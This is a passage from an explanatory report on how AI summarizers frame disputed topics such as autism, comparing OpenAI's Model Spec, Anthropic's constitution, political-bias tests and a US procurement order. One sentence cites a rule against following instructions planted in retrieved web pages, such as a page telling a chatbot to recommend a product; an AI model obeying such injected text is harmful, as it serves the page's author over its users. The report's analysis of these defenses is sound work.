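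This objection is correct, but it applies equally to deferring to consensus bodies, because someone has to decide when those bodies have settled a question. A summarizer can base the decision on reasons that readers can check. For a factual question, these include whether independent reviews agree and whether the dissenters have evidence of their own. On climate change, these reasons would have counted against the skeptics however many articles quoted them. Evidence can't settle a dispute about concepts, words or values, so there is a stronger case for including the views of the people affected.

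People will still disagree about the borderline cases. On Wikipedia they can do so in public, because every article has a discussion page and an edit history, and anyone can challenge a decision to leave a view out. A chatbot's user usually sees only the finished answer. If the model has treated an ongoing dispute as settled, the answer may contain no sign of the dispute.

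## What developers' published rules tell models to do

Users can't see why a chatbot's answer treats one dispute as open and another as settled, but they can read some of the rules that developers want their models to follow. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish long documents of these rules, and Microsoft released its own in September 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*).

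### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI describes the Model Spec as its "formal framework for model behavior" in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) told models to be objective by default and gave separate instructions for different kinds of question. The examples about autism are this report's own.

| Kind of question | Default answer | Example about autism |
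|---|---|---|
| Factual | Evidence from reliable sources, with most emphasis on the best-supported position | Do vaccines cause autism? |
| Moral | Relevant laws, norms and cultural views, usually without taking a stance | Should parents be allowed to screen embryos for autism? |
| Personal taste | Casual conversation that respects the person's taste | I like working alone. What do you think? |

Models were to answer directly and avoid "false neutrality" when no valid opposing view exists. One of OpenAI's examples is whether tall people should be allowed to play sports.

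Whether autism is a disorder is a dispute about concepts, and it has no obvious place in the table. A model that treats the question as factual will probably rely on diagnostic manuals and answer yes. OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* says that on subjects with competing cultural or ideological viewpoints, the goal is to help users explore several perspectives, so a model that puts the question in that group will describe the debate. The answer therefore depends on how the model classifies the question, and Cattan and colleagues found that models often misclassify conflicts.

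When a topic has several perspectives, OpenAI told models to describe the significant ones, "particularly those supported by reliable sources", and to give the strongest arguments for each. Models were to give each view attention according to its "level of acceptance and evidential support". This is close to Wikipedia's due weight, but acceptance and evidence can diverge. Suppose that in 2015, 90% of doctors accepted graded exercise for ME/CFS, while a careful reader of the research would have given it only 60% of the weight. In an 80-word summary, the critics would get 8 words by acceptance and 32 by evidence. OpenAI didn't explain which should count for more, or whether patients' acceptance counts at all.

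Models were also supposed to avoid subjective terms on sensitive topics unless quoting or citing a source. That would rule out using the phrase "growing scandal" about meat without attribution. The rule helps less with "persistent deficits", because a clinician may consider the phrase technical while an autistic person may consider it a judgment.

Two other rules come close to describing framing. OpenAI told models never to steer users toward an agenda, for instance through "selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints". It also classed deliberately withholding information that would materially change a user's understanding as lying. Both rules concern purpose, but in most of the experiments on framing drift, researchers had only asked for a summary, and nothing suggests that the models were pursuing an agenda. The objectivity default therefore has to cover unintended framing.

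Developers who build products on OpenAI's models could override that default. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer has the model answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know the developer has done so. A clinic could presumably have the model use the diagnostic manual's frame in the same way.

### What changed in October 2026

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company reorganized the Spec on October 29, 2026, and based it on five values. Models should be faithful to what people intend, keep harm to a minimum, be honest and open, support people's agency and act with care. OpenAI retired most of the detailed style guidance but kept objectivity as one of its stronger defaults, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). People can still ask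 for a particular perspective, but the model should not assume they want one. Mowshowitz (2026) compares the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and considers them similar in philosophy and practice.

Under the current rules, a model adapts its style to what people prefer but changes perspective only when explicitly asked. That distinction is hard to apply to terminology. If "autistic person" is a matter of style, a model that remembers that a user says it should say it too, but if the phrase expresses a perspective, the model should wait to be asked. Adapting seems right when users are describing themselves, but a model that adapts to every user would also adopt "junkie" from someone who uses the word for a brother.

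In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, the new Spec says the model should consider how a user might respond to "relevant information, overlooked consequences" or a chance to think more deliberately. This supports telling readers about disputes they didn't ask about. In 2015, patients' reports of harm from graded exercise would have counted as relevant information. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give no guidance on difficult cases. The older example about tall people has the same weakness.

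OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe an earlier update, in August 2026, that clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. The question "Why did the vaccine cause my son's autism?" contains such a premise, and an answer that starts by explaining the cause accepts it. Some people don't want a chatbot to correct them. When OpenAI compared the Spec with the public's preferences in 2025, the differences were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and critiques of pseudoscience or conspiracies.

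### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic published its constitution for Claude in January 2026. Anthropic says it uses the document at several stages of training and that Claude also uses it to create training data. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with the Model Spec's rules for action.

In *Claude's constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith compare Claude's role to that of a judge, mediator or civil servant, who serves people on every side of a dispute. By default, Claude should give balanced information on genuinely contested questions, prefer neutral words to loaded ones and not volunteer opinions on divisive issues. This restraint applies mainly to disputes that come from differing values or ambiguous evidence. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so plainly, even if some people don't want to hear it. By this standard, Claude should say that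 vaccines do not cause autism, but describe both sides of the argument over whether autism is a disorder.

The constitution also applies when an official body's position conflicts with the evidence. It says Claude's confidence should match the evidence, and Askell and Carlsmith accept that seeking the truth can mean disagreeing with experts. After the CDC rewrote its page on vaccines and autism, this guidance would have favored following the studies over the website. But a model that trusts its own reading of a few papers over a consensus body may well be the one that is wrong.

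Anthropic had set out more specific aims for political subjects in November 2025. It wanted Claude to represent several perspectives where empirical or moral consensus is lacking, and to use neutral terms "where possible". In gender medicine, "puberty blockers and hormones" is a neutral term. There may be no neutral term for autism, since a writer has to put either the person first ("person with autism") or the condition first ("autistic person").

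Anthropic also wanted Claude to be able to describe each side's views in a way that side would recognize and support. This would be a good test for summaries of testimony. The autistic adult who wrote "nothing in me needs fixing" would not recognize "copes well with symptoms" as a summary of their view.

### Summaries and testimony

Both companies wrote their rules mainly for a model that answers in its own voice, but a summarizer often relays what its sources say. OpenAI let models use subjective terms when they cite a source, but did not clearly require them to attribute a source's framing to that source. It also told models to ignore instructions in retrieved pages, unless someone with authority has delegated that authority to the pages. This rule keeps ChatGPT from following a web page's instruction to recommend a product, but it doesn't stop a model from repeating a phrase like "persistent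 deficits" as its own, because the phrase is not an instruction.

Anthropic's honesty standards apply to sincere assertions. The constitution lets Claude explain what a religious teaching means to believers without endorsing it, because the context makes the framework clear. The same reasoning applies when a user asks what a diagnostic manual contains and Claude summarizes it. It applies less well when a search answer draws on ten pages with different frameworks, because a reader may take a term like "deficits" from one of those pages for Claude's own description.

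The rules are less favorable to first-person accounts. OpenAI's preference for views backed by reliable sources could count against a patient's forum post. Anthropic's constitution similarly advises skepticism toward content from unreliable websites. Neither company distinguishes between claims that patients are well placed to make, such as how an illness feels, and claims about its cause.

Models don't always follow these rules. OpenAI acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers on more than 100 statements from such documents. It used prompts written to provoke the behavior each statement covers, and other models judged the answers. It found inconsistencies of up to 20% between a developer's rules, its models' answers and its models' judgments of those answers.

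### Tests of political even-handedness

In October 2025, OpenAI tested its models with about 500 questions on 100 topics, each worded from several political angles. It looked for five faults: presenting political opinions as the model's own, amplifying a user's emotional language, covering one side more than the other, dismissing the user's view, and refusing without good reason. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models showed about 30% less bias than their predecessors, and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers in real use showed signs of political bias. The models did worst on emotionally charged questions. A press article, *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*, objects that the company never defined "bias". The five faults serve as a working definition, but a model could avoid all of them and still give false information.

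A month later, Anthropic published a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. The prompts in each pair set the same task from opposing political sides, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether the two answers were equally thorough and engaged. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. The small gaps between the top scores mean little, especially because Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded its own answers as well as those of the other models.

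Anthropic also counted how often an answer acknowledged opposing views. Opus 4.1 did so in 46% of answers and Sonnet 4.5 in 28%. A model can therefore treat the two sides equally across a pair of prompts while most of its individual answers mention only one side. Coverage Parity has the same limitation. Many of the prompts asked for one side's case, so a low percentage is not necessarily a fault.

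Both companies have since replaced the models they tested. Newer models may score better, but their scores would still reveal little about stigma, because the tests compare left with right and many stigmatized subjects don't divide that way. A tester might ask for one essay arguing that autism needs treatment and another arguing that it needs accommodation. If both were equally long, polite and well argued, the model would get a perfect score, even if both referred to "autism sufferers". A model could also score well by making equally good cases for and against hiring autistic people.

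OpenAI's check for amplified emotional language is more relevant, since a model that repeats "junkie" from the user's question does something similar, but the check is for political language. The tests also don't measure whether a model summarizing several pages repeats a source's judgment without attribution.

### Federal purchasing rules

On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which allows US federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means answering factual questions truthfully, prioritizing historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledging uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" means not manipulating answers in favor of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).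 Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

The White House budget office followed with guidance on December 11, 2025, which requires agencies to write the principles into their contracts for language models and gave them until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing procedures. At a minimum, agencies ask vendors for an acceptable use policy, model documentation, a user guide and a way to report answers that break the principles. The order also lets vendors disclose ideological judgments through documents such as specifications and system prompts, so publishing something like the Model Spec can help a company comply.

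The rules cover federal purchases, not the chatbots the public uses, although a company may find it easier to train one model for both. The truth-seeking principle is close to what OpenAI and Anthropic ask for. The neutrality principle is more contentious because the order takes sides. It associates DEI with several concepts, including "transgenderism," a word many transgender people reject because it makes being transgender sound like an ideology. A model that avoided the word because it is loaded would be following Anthropic's advice on neutral terms, but an official could see the omission as a political choice.

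Agencies also judge whether the models they buy comply. The health department defended the CDC's new text on vaccines and autism, and it could in theory decide that a chatbot contradicting that text was not truth-seeking. The vendor would have a strong reply, because the truth-seeking principle refers to scientific inquiry.

### Three summaries of the autism passages

The three 80-word summaries below are illustrations written for comparison, not model output. They use only the invented passages attributed to the diagnostic manual, the autistic adult and the magazine.

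Deferring to the manual:

> Adults with autism spectrum disorder have persistent deficits in social communication, along with restricted and repetitive behavior. The disorder begins in early development and has a substantial genetic component. Its symptoms impair functioning at work and in relationships, and one patient reports being barely able to speak by Friday. Clinicians should assess patients for co-occurring anxiety and depression and offer structured psychosocial intervention. Thousands more adults suspect they have the disorder, and clinics report waiting lists of two years.

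Only this version includes a warning to look out for anxiety and depression, which could matter more to someone's health than anything else in the passages. A model that always follows the manual will also give similar answers to everyone. But this version turns the adult's exhaustion into a symptom. It leaves out the strip lights, the small talk and the quiet room, so a reader would not learn that changing the office might help. It also describes the adult as a "patient", although the passage mentions no treatment.

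Giving each voice equal space:

A diagnostic manual describes autism as a partly genetic disorder that involves social deficits, impairs functioning at work and in relationships, and calls for psychosocial intervention. An autistic adult says nothing in them needs fixing and they work well in a quiet room, though strip lights and small talk exhaust them. A magazine says Daniel, who was diagnosed at 38 after decades of being thought difficult, struggles with parties but has a gift for spotting errors.

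Each source gets 26 or 27 words, and the reader can see where every claim comes from. The summary keeps the adult's explanation of the exhaustion. However, the genetic component now looks like the manual's opinion, and Daniel's talent takes up as much room as a description meant to cover all autistic adults. The summary also omits the waiting lists, which would be useful to anyone seeking a diagnosis. Equal space suggests that the three sources are arguing with each other, when they mostly discuss different things. Neither OpenAI's rules nor Anthropic's call for this kind of balance.

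Treating each kind of disagreement separately, with attribution:

> Autism begins in early development and has a substantial genetic component. A diagnostic manual calls it a disorder that impairs functioning and recommends psychosocial intervention. One adult, who identifies as "autistic", says nothing in them needs fixing, although strip lights and small talk can leave them barely able to speak by Friday. They work well with written instructions and a quiet room. Someone could use both the intervention and these adjustments. Clinics report two-year waiting lists as thousands of people suspect they are autistic.

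This version states the facts about development and genes without attribution, but attributes "disorder" to the manual and "nothing in them needs fixing" to the adult. It puts the adult's own term in quotation marks and presents the two remedies as compatible. It fits both companies' rules best because it attributes only the contested descriptions.

It has drawbacks too. It leaves out Daniel and the advice about anxiety and depression. The passages include only one person with the adult's view, so the summary attributes it to "one adult", which still sounds weaker than "a diagnostic manual" even though many autistic people share that view. The last sentence applies "autistic" to thousands of people who may prefer another term. The model also has to sort the claims correctly. If it had classified "disorder" as a fact, the summary would have opened with the manual's framing and attributed only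 the adult's objection.
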